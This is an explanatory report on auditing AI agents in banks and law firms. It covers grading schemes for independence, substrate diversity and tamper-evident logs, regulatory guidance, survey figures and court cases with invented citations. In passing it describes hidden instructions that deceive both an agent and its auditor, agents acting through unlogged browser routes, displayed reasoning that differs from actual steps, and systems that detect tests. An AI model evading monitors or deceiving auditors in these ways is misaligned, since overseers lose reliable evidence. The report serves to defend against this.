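Next, an internal audit team repeats the matching with a second agent, which uses the same model family and reads the log provider's records. The grades are (1, 0, 1). The instruction that deceived the first agent will tend to deceive the second, and the operator can still rewrite the log. The overall grade is still 0.

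In the strongest of the three audits, an outside firm uses another vendor's model, and ordinary code does the matching. The agent runs on secure hardware and has a tamper-evident log. The code finds the duplicate invoice and a check of the log exposes the rewrite, but the hidden instruction might still get past both models. The grades are (2, 3, 3), and only changing who appoints and pays the auditor could raise the overall grade from 2 to 3.

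### What the model predicts

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many of the faults that the agent misses each audit would find and report. If the records are good enough to show a fault at all, then

P(found and reported) = d × c

The chance that the auditor reports a fault it has found, d, is set at 0.6 for an internal team, 0.9 for an outside firm and 1 for an auditor that a third party appoints. If the agent and the auditor each miss 10% of faults, the common-shock model puts the chance that the auditor catches a fault the agent missed, c, at 9.9% for substrate grade 0, 29.0% for grade 1, 50.9% for grade 2 and 85.9% for grade 3. Ordinary code catches every duplicate invoice, and a tamper-evident log exposes every rewrite.

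| Audit | Grades | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log | Secret cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal team, same model family, provider's logs | (1, 0, 1) | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Outside firm, same model family, tamper-evident logs | (2, 0, 2) | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90% | 8.9% |
| Internal team, different substrate, attested records | (1, 3, 3) | 51.6% | 60% | 60% | 51.6% |
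| Outside firm, different substrate, attested records | (2, 3, 3) | 77.3% | 90% | 90% | 77.3% |
| Regulator's auditor, different substrate, provider's logs | (3, 3, 1) | 85.9% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

These detection rates were not measured but calculated from parameters that Ghanem and Al-Bander set themselves. Only the value for substrate grade 2 draws on AI data, which comes from Kohli's nine judges, who compared sentences and did no auditing. The model also leaves out anything the human auditors find on their own, so 5.9% is only what the second agent adds. An internal auditor who opens the invoices might well spot the duplicate.

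In the worst case, the internal team with a different substrate finds about six times as many faults as the outside firm that uses the agent's own model. Much of this gap comes from the chosen parameters. An outside firm's reporting rate is 1.5 times an internal team's, while the catch rate at substrate grade 3 is 8.7 times the rate at grade 0. Still, the internal team would have to suppress about nine in ten of its findings to do as badly as the outside firm.

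Other plausible inputs change the numbers a lot. The 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7% if the shared part of the two agents' misses varies from 80% to 95% and the internal team reports between 40% and 80% of its findings. The top substrate grade is also uncertain. If its extra models are no more diverse than Kohli's judges, the worst case falls from 77.3% to 45.8% for the outside firm with a different substrate, and from 51.6% to 30.6% for the internal team. The zeros don't depend on these values, because an auditor cannot find a fault that leaves no trustworthy record.

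### Is the lowest grade a good summary?

Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the minimum rule on all 64 combinations of grades. The rule overstated worst-case detection for 26.6% of combinations and understated it for 23.4%. A simple average overstated it for 92.2%. Multiplying the grades overstated it for 15.6% but understated it for 34.4%. Ghanem and Al-Bander keep the minimum rule partly because it is easy to read and shows which axis is weakest.

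They have several doubts about the grading. The three scales are separate, so a 2 for control of the auditor isn't necessarily as good as a 2 for substrate. Splitting one level in two could change an audit's grade without any change to the audit itself. Grade 1 covers audits with worst-case detection anywhere from 0% to 51.6%. Their suggested minimum for high-risk agents, (2, 2, 2), reaches 45.8%. The internal team with a different substrate reaches 51.6% but fails to meet that minimum because of its reporting line.

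Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore describe these minimums as placeholders and want auditors to publish all three grades. A bank should probably treat a low overall grade as a reason to look at the weak axis, and should not choose between two audits based on the overall grade alone.

### How a witnessed log works

To raise the evidence grade from 1 to 2, a bank needs a log that its own operators and log provider cannot rewrite without detection. Khan and K S's log offers this protection only if an outsider holds its latest fingerprint. Ghanem and Al-Bander recommend logs that give an outside witness a fingerprint of the whole log and make single records easy to check.

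Take a log with four records, whose fingerprints are h₁ to h₄. A function H combines two fingerprints into one:

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂)

h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

The bank sends the root to the witness. To prove later that record 3 was in the log, the bank gives the auditor that record, h₄ and h₁₂. The auditor calculates h₃ from the record, then h₃₄ and the root, and compares the result with the witness's copy. If anyone has changed the record, the roots won't match. Even in a log of a million records, a proof for one record needs only about 20 fingerprints. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's.

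Each record also carries a digital signature, which shows whose key signed it. But the witness can protect only records already included in a root. If the bank sends one root a day, someone who controls the signing key may have hours to replace an embarrassing record.

Evidence grade 3 deals with records that someone invents before they reach the log. The agent runs on secure hardware, which produces a signed statement of which code and settings are running. Only that code can use the signing key, so a provider can't use it to sign invented records. Ghanem and Al-Bander caution that this proves which code ran, not that it behaved correctly. An attacker who breaks the hardware could also defeat this protection.

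### An intact record can be incomplete

An auditor can misjudge how much an authentic record covers. Joel Hillier of Certisyn, which provides verification infrastructure, applied the three grades to his company's own register of 3,413 public web addresses. He excluded 82 addresses because the tool might have read only part of the page. For 74 of these, it had stopped at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its reading limit. The fingerprint of such a page is correct and anyone can verify it, but it covers only the first part.

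Ghanem and Al-Bander want each important record to state whether the observation finished, what population it came from, and what the auditor left out and why. They keep this statement separate from the evidence grade because better protection against tampering cannot supply missing information. An auditor should draw conclusions only about what the record is known to cover.

Suppose a witnessed log contains every request that a bank's payments agent sends through the official payments connector. If the agent can also use a browser in which an employee is logged in to the payments platform, it could make a transfer that the log doesn't record, and an auditor could verify every entry and still miss it. The auditor should compare the log with the platform's own list of transfers.

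### What an auditor needs to see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four main kinds of access.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Standard tests and manual attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probability of each possible word | Attacks that use those probabilities |
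| White-box | The model's weights and internal activity, and the ability to retrain it | Stronger attacks, study of how it works, a search for dormant abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data, deployment details and internal test results | Checks of the developer's methods, better-targeted tests |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) argues that an auditor with only black-box access can try just a tiny share of the possible inputs and cannot test a filter separately from the model behind it. A developer who knows the tests can also correct those particular answers without fixing the underlying fault. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit, because it provides direct evidence of how the system behaves, works for any kind of model and carries less risk than deeper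 access. The two papers are compatible, since black-box access can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

A bank that buys its model as a service usually can't give an auditor the weights, because it doesn't have them. For many claims this matters little. For example, an auditor who wants to know whether an agent can move funds will learn more from its permissions than from the model's weights. The weights matter more for claims about the model itself, such as whether it has a harmful ability that ordinary tests don't bring out. An auditor hired by the supplier would have to check for such an ability. Casper and colleagues suggest letting these auditors run any analysis they like on the model without being able to copy it.

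Auditors must also decide how much to trust an agent's written reasoning. AIUC advises against treating it as a reliable account of what happened, because a model's displayed reasoning may differ from the steps that produced the action. It recommends using records of what the agent retrieved, which tools it called, whose permissions it used, what people approved or overrode, and what happened as a result. If an agent says it checked a payment, an auditor can compare that claim with the tool's record, but there is no equivalent way to verify an agent's written claim that it was careful.

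### What the available audits cover

Companies can already get certificates for AI management and for particular agent systems, while audits of whole AI developers are mostly still a proposal.

| Scheme | What someone examines | Who pays | What the result doesn't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A firm's system for managing AI | The firm | How any particular agent behaves |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | The bodies that issue those certificates | Normally the certification body | Whether the auditor's tools share the agent's model, or whether someone could have altered the logs |
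| AIUC-1 | The controls and behaviour of a named agent system | Presumably the company that wants the certificate | Whether a bank has configured the agent safely for its own use |
| AI Assurance Levels | A developer of the most capable models | Now mostly donors and developers | What a bank's agent can do with its tools and credentials |

ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets rules for certifiers, including on impartiality. Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that it covers only the principal axis. A certifier could meet the standard's rules and still use the agent's own model to review records that the agent's operator can edit.

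An AIUC-1 audit examines the deployment more directly. External auditors accredited for AIUC-1 assess the controls. AIUC runs repeated technical tests, reviews the material and then issues the certificate. For the refund agent, the auditors would check its controls, and a tester would try to make it issue unauthorized refunds.

AIUC itself warns against treating certification as assurance for a deployment. A certificate normally shows that a system meets set criteria, but the bank needs to know whether the controls are suitable and effective for its own use of the agent. For example, a supplier could obtain AIUC-1 certification for a refund agent with a $100 cap, and a bank could then install it with a $10,000 cap. AIUC's conflict of interest is greater here because it both writes the standard and does part of the testing.

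The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) promotes audits of the companies that develop frontier models. Miles Brundage launched it in January (Kahn, 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*). It had raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of AI companies (The Decoder, *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out AVERI's plan and proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Two of the paper's authors work at AIUC.

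| Level | Length | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | Obvious dangers and failed safeguards in one system | Gaps between documents and practice, any concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Negligence and cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
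| AAL-3 | Years | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Collusion or compromised monitoring equipment | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small secret training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

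Proponents of company-wide audits argue that an accurate report on one system can give a false picture of the rest. A developer might show auditors its well-controlled public product while its staff use an internal version with broader permissions. A bank could similarly submit its best payments agent and leave out a dozen that other departments have built.

An auditor must also confirm that the tested system is the one in use. Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) call the risk of deception in such tests the "Volkswagen problem", after the carmaker whose software recognised emissions tests and cut pollution during them. At AAL-2, auditors would compare statistical signatures of the tested and deployed models. The comparison would also catch honest mistakes, such as the supplier's switch between two Claude models in Yang's study.

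### Cost, secrecy and capture

The main reason to pay an outside auditor is that a firm's own staff may fail to look for bad news or to pass it on. The costs in the table are very uncertain estimates for frontier developers, and an audit of a single bank agent should be much cheaper. But even at $20,000 each, outside audits of 1,000 agents would cost $20 million, so a bank would have to reserve them for shared platforms and its riskiest agents. Several banks could also share an audit of a common supplier. If 50 banks split a $1 million audit, each would pay $20,000, but each would still have to check its own configuration.

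AIUC warns that relying on a few assurance providers or test methods can create correlated false confidence. If 50 banks rely on the same tests and those tests miss a fault, all 50 will be wrongly confident.

Confidentiality is an obstacle, but other industries have found ways to handle it. Companies considering a merger let a small "clean team" study secret data in an isolated environment. Brundage and colleagues suggest similar arrangements for AI, including work on the company's premises and on monitored computers. Auditors also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer who sees them can prepare for them. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried software that protects both sides' secrets, though only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

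Capture is harder to prevent, because an auditor whose fee doesn't depend on the result may still soften a report to keep the client. AI evaluators also depend on developers for access to the next model, which may matter more to them than the fee. Brundage and colleagues recommend public disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts, and waiting periods for staff who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want a body that inspects the auditors, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States.

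Brundage and colleagues say that research into other ways of paying auditors is urgent. Insurers, regulators, large customers or an industry levy could pay instead. Insurers look promising because an overly generous audit could cost them money. Brundage and colleagues don't choose among these options because there is little evidence on how well they work.

Some of the best evidence comes from a field experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo and colleagues, 2013). Some factories kept choosing and paying their own auditors. For others, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had their work rechecked. The assigned auditors reported pollution more truthfully, and the factories they audited then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't show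 how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. It does suggest that a bank's supervisor could get more honest audits from the same auditors by changing how they are chosen, paid and checked.

There are also too few qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people work full-time on outside safety assessments of frontier AI, and many experts own shares in the companies they would audit. In other fields, a client that supplies more than 10% or 15% of an auditor's revenue is often considered a threat to its independence. To stay under 10%, an auditor would need more than ten clients of equal size, which is difficult when there are so few frontier developers. Auditors of banks' agents should find enough clients more easily because there are thousands of banks, but they need to understand both payments and language models.

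### When the auditor is an AI system

AI auditors could ease the shortage, and they can examine every case, whereas people usually check a sample. Suppose a bank's agent has processed 100,000 invoices and missed faults in 1,000 of them. A person who checks 60 invoices at random has a 45% chance of seeing any of those faults. An AI auditor from the same model family, with the modelled catch rate of 9.9%, would find about 99 of them. That would be enough to alert the bank to a common fault, even though the audit gets grade 0 for substrate. But the same auditor would miss a single fraudulent invoice for $5 million about 90% of the time.

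Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an AI auditor the same way as any other auditor. If a model audits invoices drafted by a model from the same family, the substrate grade is 0. They also want auditors to publish how often a tool raises false alarms, because a tool that flags every invoice will catch every fault. In another test, Certisyn's verification tool raised no false alarms on 60 clean cases. By the 3/n rule, its actual false alarm rate could still be as high as 5%, or about 5,000 false alarms in 100,000 clean invoices.

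Audit firms don't seem to check their tools this carefully. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a review by the Financial Reporting Council, Britain's audit regulator, which found that the six largest firms did not formally monitor how automated tools affected the quality of their audits.

AI systems can also review the assurance case itself. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, put the rules into prompts and tested four models on assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. DeepSeek-R1 gave the best reviews, followed by GPT-4.1, ahead of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the ranking is less useful now than the method.

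Yu and colleagues scored how coherent, useful and informative the reviews were. A bank would also need to know how many serious flaws a reviewer misses. It could plant defeaters in a sound assurance case and count how many the model finds. One might be the "duplicate" field that lets the alert agent close a case indirectly. Some planted defeaters should require facts from outside the document, because a model that reads only the assurance case cannot discover an undocumented connection between two programs.

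Under Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol, AI systems may gather evidence and suggest findings, but a named person must issue the opinion. That person could still approve whatever the AI suggests, so an audit firm should test its signatories with planted errors, as a bank would test its analysts.

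## What rules require and what firms and supervisors report

Regulators in finance and law mostly hold a firm or a professional responsible for an AI agent's work and let them decide how to check it. None of the rules described here requires a bank or law firm to hire an outside auditor for every agent it uses.

### Guidance for banks

In bank supervision, the closest thing to an assurance case is model risk management, which involves checking the models that banks use to score borrowers, price loans or detect suspicious payments. In 2011 American regulators asked banks to subject such models to "effective challenge", meaning critical review by objective people who understand them.

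Three American agencies replaced that guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve issued the new text as *SR 26-2* (2026), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a matching bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance covers testing, validation, monitoring and products that banks buy from vendors. But it excludes generative and agentic AI, which the agencies call "novel and rapidly evolving".

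Their definition of a model also excludes much of what surrounds an agent. A model has to apply statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates, so software that follows fixed rules doesn't count. At the imagined bank whose agent sorts financial-crime alerts, the guidance covers any statistical software that raises the alerts. It doesn't cover the agent that reads them, an LLM judge that checks the agent, or a fixed rule that stops the agent from closing a case. A validator could therefore follow the guidance closely and never examine the step at which the agent might dismiss a real case of money laundering.

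The exclusion is defensible. Validators can compare a credit score's predictions with actual defaults, but they have no equally simple check for an agent that writes case narratives, and detailed guidance on agents would soon be out of date. However, the exclusion leaves banks with the least guidance on the systems they understand least. In principle, a bank could even take a task out of scope by replacing a statistical model with an agent.

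The agencies still expect a bank's own risk management and governance to guide its controls on tools the guidance excludes, according to a footnote quoted in Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026), a vendor's blog post. Even for models within its scope, the guidance sets no enforceable standards. The OCC expects it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. According to KPMG (2026), supervisors will criticise a bank only when weak risk management is linked to unsafe practices or a breach of law. The agencies planned to ask for information about banks' use of agentic AI.

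British regulators, by contrast, consider that existing rules, including SS1/23, already apply to AI, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. SS1/23 is a 2023 statement on model risk from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Its definition of a model covers qualitative outputs as well as numbers, so the alert agent could count as a model in London but not in New York. SS1/23 applies to banks with permission to calculate their capital using their own models. The PRA expects these banks to have models validated independently, but the validators can be the bank's own staff.

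### Newer documents on agents in finance

Financial authorities have also begun to write about agents directly. Singapore's SAFR, from July 2026, is a reference model for checking agents' actions at runtime. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) has drafted sound practices for financial firms. In Britain, the FCA published *The Mills Review* in July and, in October, *AI in financial services* (2026), which gives examples of good and poor practice.

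| Document | Status | Testing and independent validation | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SR 26-2 | Guidance for American banks | Recommended for conventional models, with agents excluded | No duty |
| SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations for some British banks | Expected for anything that counts as a model | No duty |
| SAFR | A design that firms can adopt | No duty | No duty |
| FSB draft | Draft practices that don't bind firms | No duty unless a national authority adopts them | No duty |
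| Mills Review | Recommendations to the FCA | No duty on firms | No duty |
| FCA examples | Illustrations of how to meet existing duties | Good practice | No duty |

A runtime check takes place after an agent decides to act but before the action takes effect. Separate software can confirm which agent is making the request, who authorised the action and whether it is within the agent's limits, then allow it, block it or ask a person to decide. The log of these decisions would be good evidence that a control works in live use, but not that the agent does its work well.

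The FSB can't itself impose duties on a bank. The advice that firms consider outside assessors came from AIUC's response to the FSB's consultation, not from the FSB.

Sheldon Mills, the FCA executive who led the review, also argued against rushing to write rules. He expects the risk to shift from harm within one firm towards harm across the financial system as firms and consumers delegate more to agents. His seven recommendations include monitoring the move to autonomous models and expanding the FCA's AI Lab, where firms can test systems with the regulator's help. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA is putting six of the seven into practice.

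The October examples have more bearing on a firm's daily work. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice* (2026) reports that they consist of 20 short case studies and create no new requirements. They illustrate firms' existing duties, such as the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to work towards good outcomes for retail customers. A firm that ignored the examples would probably find it harder to convince a supervisor that it had met those duties.

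Other British authorities take a similar position. In its guidance on customer-facing agents, the Competition and Markets Authority asks businesses to train and test the agents to respect consumer rights and to maintain regular human oversight, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). In a joint statement with the FCA and two other regulators, it also said that an agent's autonomy doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it.

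Under section 166 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, British supervisors can still require an outside report on a particular firm from a "skilled person", and can choose that person themselves at the firm's expense. This comes close to the top grade for control of the auditor on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale. Supervisors could presumably use this power to examine an AI agent, but only case by case rather than as a routine audit.

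Members of Parliament on the Treasury Committee criticised the lack of specific rules and accused the authorities of a "wait and see" approach. Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, rejected that description on the Bank's behalf in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*. She later warned that agents could require changes to financial regulation, according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*.

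HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that Hong Kong's securities regulator wants controls to match an agent's permissions and potential impact, and does not require a person to approve every output or action. This seems sensible given how easily people start approving things automatically. It also makes it more important to set the permissions correctly and ensure that someone can step in.

### What lawyers have to check

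The American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI in July 2024. The opinion is advisory, but it interprets model rules on which most states base their own. Under the opinion, a lawyer must reasonably understand what a tool can and can't do, protect client information, and check the tool's output as thoroughly as the tool and task require. Managers must set AI policies and make sure staff are trained.

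The ABA opinion gives an example that comes close to a test of the tool. A lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts may not have to read them all if the lawyer has already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set against the contracts and found the summaries accurate. The opinion sets no sample size. If a lawyer checks 30 summaries and finds no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 10% under the 3/n rule, or 100 wrong summaries in a set of 1,000.

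In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorised Garfield.Law, a firm built around AI, in 2025. The firm helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The SRA wanted to be satisfied that the firm could check the quality of its work, keep client information confidential and avoid conflicts of interest. The system may not propose case law, because language models are prone to inventing it, and it takes each step only after the client approves. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the system produces.

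These conditions closely resemble a bounded claim because they set a narrow domain, prohibit an action, require approval and make someone accountable. The client's approval is probably the weakest of them. A plumber who is owed £3,000 can decide whether to send a letter before action but usually can't tell whether it is legally correct, so the software and the solicitors have to ensure that it is. The SRA authorised the firm, not the software, and did not announce any outside audit of the system.

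Courts focus on the documents that lawyers file. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, began requiring lawyers to certify either that no generative AI had drafted any part of a filing or that a human had checked the AI's text against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. The imagined law firm's automatic citation check wouldn't have met this requirement unless a person also checked the text. The federal appeals court that covers Texas considered a similar certificate and decided against it in 2024. Rule 11 already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry, and courts could punish false citations.

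None of these duties requires an audit of the agent itself. The implicit argument is that the client is safe if a competent lawyer verifies every document, however bad the software is. This works fairly well for one brief with 40 citations, but less well for thousands of contracts, because the lawyer then relies on a sample and the agent's quality matters much more. A law firm would then need the kind of evidence that bank validators collect, but no professional rule specifies it.

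### Auditing the developer or the deployment

The European Union's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems show that they meet its requirements, but it seldom requires an outside check. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, including judging a person's creditworthiness, the provider assesses its own system, a procedure called internal control. Assessment by an accredited outside organisation, a "notified body", is required mainly for some biometric systems and for AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices.

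A bank that builds a lending agent for its own use would normally be the provider, so it would assess itself. The entry on credit covers only natural persons, so it excludes credit memos on large companies, such as the ones DBS prepares. A law firm's drafting agent is generally not covered either, because the entry on justice concerns courts and similar bodies. The EU has postponed the duties for the listed uses until December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products until August 2028.

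Illinois will require audits of frontier developers from 2028. These audits can cover things a bank can't see, such as how the developer tested a model for dangerous abilities and whether it followed its own safety procedures. But the developer's auditor wouldn't know that a particular bank had connected the model to a payments platform and assigned one analyst to approve 400 cases a day, so the bank would still need to examine its own deployment.

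The distinction matters for laws as well as for banks. A law that required audits only of developers would do little to prevent an agent from emptying a customer's account. If legislators are worried about deception learned in training, requiring audits only of banks would not help much either.

### What the FCA found

In the FCA's October examples, some firms had no formal process for testing, challenging and approving a use of AI, which left gaps in their documentation, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026). An outside auditor would have little to examine at such a firm. Other firms deployed tools before organising their governance, and when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to report them or challenge a decision.

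Several firms accepted vendors' assurances without testing them, although the firms remain accountable for outsourced AI. Another firm built a product around a single model and had to redesign it when the supplier retired the model. One firm designed its service to avoid depending on a single provider. A firm that used AI to reword its responses to complaints first tested the new wording on a sample of consumers, who found it clearer.

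The FCA is also sceptical of human review as a general solution. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) reports the regulator's warning that manual review can give firms false comfort while problems in the model or its governance remain. This is consistent with the experiments on automation bias, though the FCA's examples don't include a measured miss rate. The FCA also encourages firms to keep an inventory of their agents and to stress-test systems before deployment. An inventory that records which model each agent uses lets a bank identify the agents it needs to retest after a model update.

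The FCA wants assurance for agents to be "continuous" and "conditional", according to The Paypers' report of an FCA speech. The expiry dates and invalidation lists in an Agent Reliability Profile are one way to do this. The FCA also expects firms to include significant AI failures and near-misses in their incident reports. If an agent tries a forbidden transfer 50 times in one night, a firm could file one report or 50, so the FCA will have to define a near-miss carefully.

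A month earlier, the FCA had published what firms told it about frontier AI and cyber resilience. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) reports that the topics included "harness engineering", which the FCA defines broadly as the environment, controls and processes around a model. The FCA's page set no new expectations, but it suggests that supervisors have begun to consider what surrounds a model as well as the model itself.

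The FCA chose its examples to teach a lesson and did not publish how many firms it examined for each one. The examples show that a bank can go wrong by trusting its vendor, but not how common this is.

### What firms told the Bank of England

Figures on how common these practices are come from *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), the Bank of England's survey with the FCA, published on 26 October. Legal 500 reports that 196 firms responded and 86% of them used AI. The more detailed results generally come from the 105 firms that completed the full survey. The table adds figures from Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026).

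| Finding | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Had deployed AI agents | 80% |
| Had agents with broad autonomy | 2% |
| Had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards | 94% |
| Had a central governance or model-risk forum | 84% |
| Relied on deep technical understanding of systems built in-house | 77% |
| Relied on deep technical understanding of third-party systems | 24% |
| Relied on vendor assurance and contracts for highly material third-party systems | 81% |

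Most of the agents supported decisions that people made and carried out. Even counting planned deployments, fewer than 10% of respondents expected agents to approve customer outcomes, execute trades or initiate payments. The hypothetical payments agent, which may investigate but not pay, is therefore much closer to current British practice than one that releases money.

For oversight, firms commonly reported human approval, review before deployment and checks on vendors, but less often reported continued monitoring, tests for data leakage and periodic review. This is a poor fit for agents because a supplier can change the model soon after the firm has finished its review. Reliance on vendor assurance is also most worrying for the most important systems. Third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms rated as highly material, compared with 39% of all reported AI systems.

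The 80% figure represents about 84 of the 105 full responses, and it is uncertain how far it applies to other firms. The share among all 196 respondents would be 43% if none of the other 91 had agents, and it can't exceed 86%, because the remaining 14% used no AI. The 2% figure for broad autonomy represents about two of the 105 firms, so it could easily double or halve in the next survey without any real change in the industry. Comparisons with the 75% of firms that used AI in 2024 also need care, because the respondents and the scope of the questions changed.

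### What self-reports leave out

Surveys from elsewhere give very different impressions. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their licensed affiliates between July and August 2026, and HK01 reports that 30% were using agents and another 25% were running pilots. EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026) reports a survey of 1,754 business and government leaders across many sectors, in which 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% cited initiating financial transactions as an example.

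These results may be consistent with the British ones. An agent can approve a material decision in one narrow task without having broad autonomy, and firms may disagree about what counts as an agent. A single percentage for "companies using autonomous agents" is therefore hard to interpret without the question the firms were asked.

A bigger problem is that the people answering may not know the truth. A bank can honestly report that people make the decisions because its software requires analysts' approval, even if the analysts approve every recommendation within seconds.

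Self-reports of errors have a similar weakness. In EY's survey, 99% of organisations reported an issue or near miss with an agent in the past year, but the survey counted actions that controls had blocked and didn't measure severity. Among organisations that reported an incorrect action, 77% of those with monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all of their agents stopped every such action before it took effect, compared with 62% of the others. EY notes that this is a correlation. The comparison includes only errors that somebody noticed, and organisations with poor detection probably miss more errors.

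None of these surveys measured how often a firm's safeguards all miss the same error, so a firm that truthfully reports three safeguards may have little more protection than a firm with one. Supervisors could get better evidence by asking firms for counts from logs and tests, such as how many planted errors reviewers caught last quarter. The results would be comparable across firms only if the planted errors were of similar difficulty.

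### The same suppliers at many firms

The survey provides useful evidence about one shared cause of failure, which is reliance on the same few suppliers. According to Lewis Silkin, the three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported, and the three largest suppliers of models through an API (a connection between programs) accounted for 54%. The largest supplier in each group must have at least a third of the top three's combined share, which is about 26% for cloud and computing and 18% for models.

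Counts of relationships are a rough measure, because one firm may use a supplier for a minor chatbot and another may use it for every payment. They still show how a fault could reach many firms at once. If a fraudster found a way to word invoices that got past the largest supplier's model, they could try the same invoice on every firm that uses that supplier, which accounts for at least 18 of every 100 reported relationships. Each bank's assurance case might give its own miss rate accurately without showing how many other banks would miss the same invoice on the same day.

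An outage is the easiest shared failure to prepare for, because everyone can see it. A bank can arrange a second supplier and practise switching to it. Firms described many of their cloud relationships as highly critical and hard to replace, yet only a minority had tested their exit plans. The second supplier's system is a new deployment, so it also needs testing before an outage. If most banks choose the same second supplier, it may not have enough capacity for all of them at once.

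A shared blind spot is harder to deal with. If agents at 30 banks dismiss the same kind of money laundering, nothing alerts the banks, so they have no reason to use their exit plans. Changing suppliers may not help either, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. As within a single bank, fixed rules and human investigators who haven't seen the agent's answer seem to offer better protection, provided the banks don't all buy the same rules.

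One bank can't find this problem by examining its own agents, because the evidence is spread across many firms. Supervisors are better placed, since they can compare incident reports and ask which model version each affected agent was using. The FCA's plan to include near-misses in these reports would help, because similar blocked transfers at ten banks could reveal a common fault before any money is lost.

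British law also lets the Treasury designate a supplier as a "critical third party". The financial regulators can then set resilience requirements for that supplier and demand information from it directly, so hundreds of banks don't each have to negotiate for it. These powers suit outages and security failures better than they suit a model that is always available but misreads the same invoice at every bank that uses it.

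## What incidents have shown

In an assurance case, a defeater is a reason a claim might be false, and an incident is a defeater that has already occurred. A court judgment or near-miss report can show which claim about a system was false, which safeguards all missed the problem, and who eventually noticed it.

Courts provide some of the fullest public accounts of incidents, because judges question the people involved and publish their findings. The lawyers in these cases mostly used ordinary chatbots, not agents. But their final safeguard was a person checking the brief before signing it, as it is at the imagined firm whose agent drafts motions.

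### Invented cases in court filings

In the High Court case *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), a man wanted a London council to house him while it reviewed its decision on his case. His barrister signed a document that cited five non-existent cases and described the council's power to house him as a duty. Haringey Law Centre, the charity that instructed her, did not check barristers' citations because its staff had not imagined that a barrister would cite a non-existent case. The barrister was still in training and said that nobody had checked her written work, though her chambers deny that they supervised her poorly.

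In an assurance case, the false claim would be that someone other than the author had confirmed each citation. The law centre assumed that the barrister had checked the citations, and by her own account nobody was checking her work. The council's solicitor discovered the problem when he couldn't find the cases. The law centre asked the barrister for copies of them, but a month later its solicitor approved her draft reply, which dismissed the errors as cosmetic, after changing only "me" and "I" to "we".

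The court could not establish where the fake cases came from. The barrister denied using AI tools for her research, but later said she might have unknowingly relied on AI summaries in search results. The judge who first heard the matter said he could not determine whether she had used AI. She had deleted her list of cases on a senior colleague's advice, so the High Court never saw it.

The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026) describes a New York trademark case in which a lawyer, by his own account, put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself. Fourteen of the 60 cases cited did not exist. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment against his client.

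Three independent checks that each caught half of the invented cases would miss one in eight. For 14 to remain, the draft would have needed about 112 invented cases, which is unlikely because the brief cites 60 cases. The AI reviews may have missed mostly the same invented cases, failed to check the citations, or added more invented cases.

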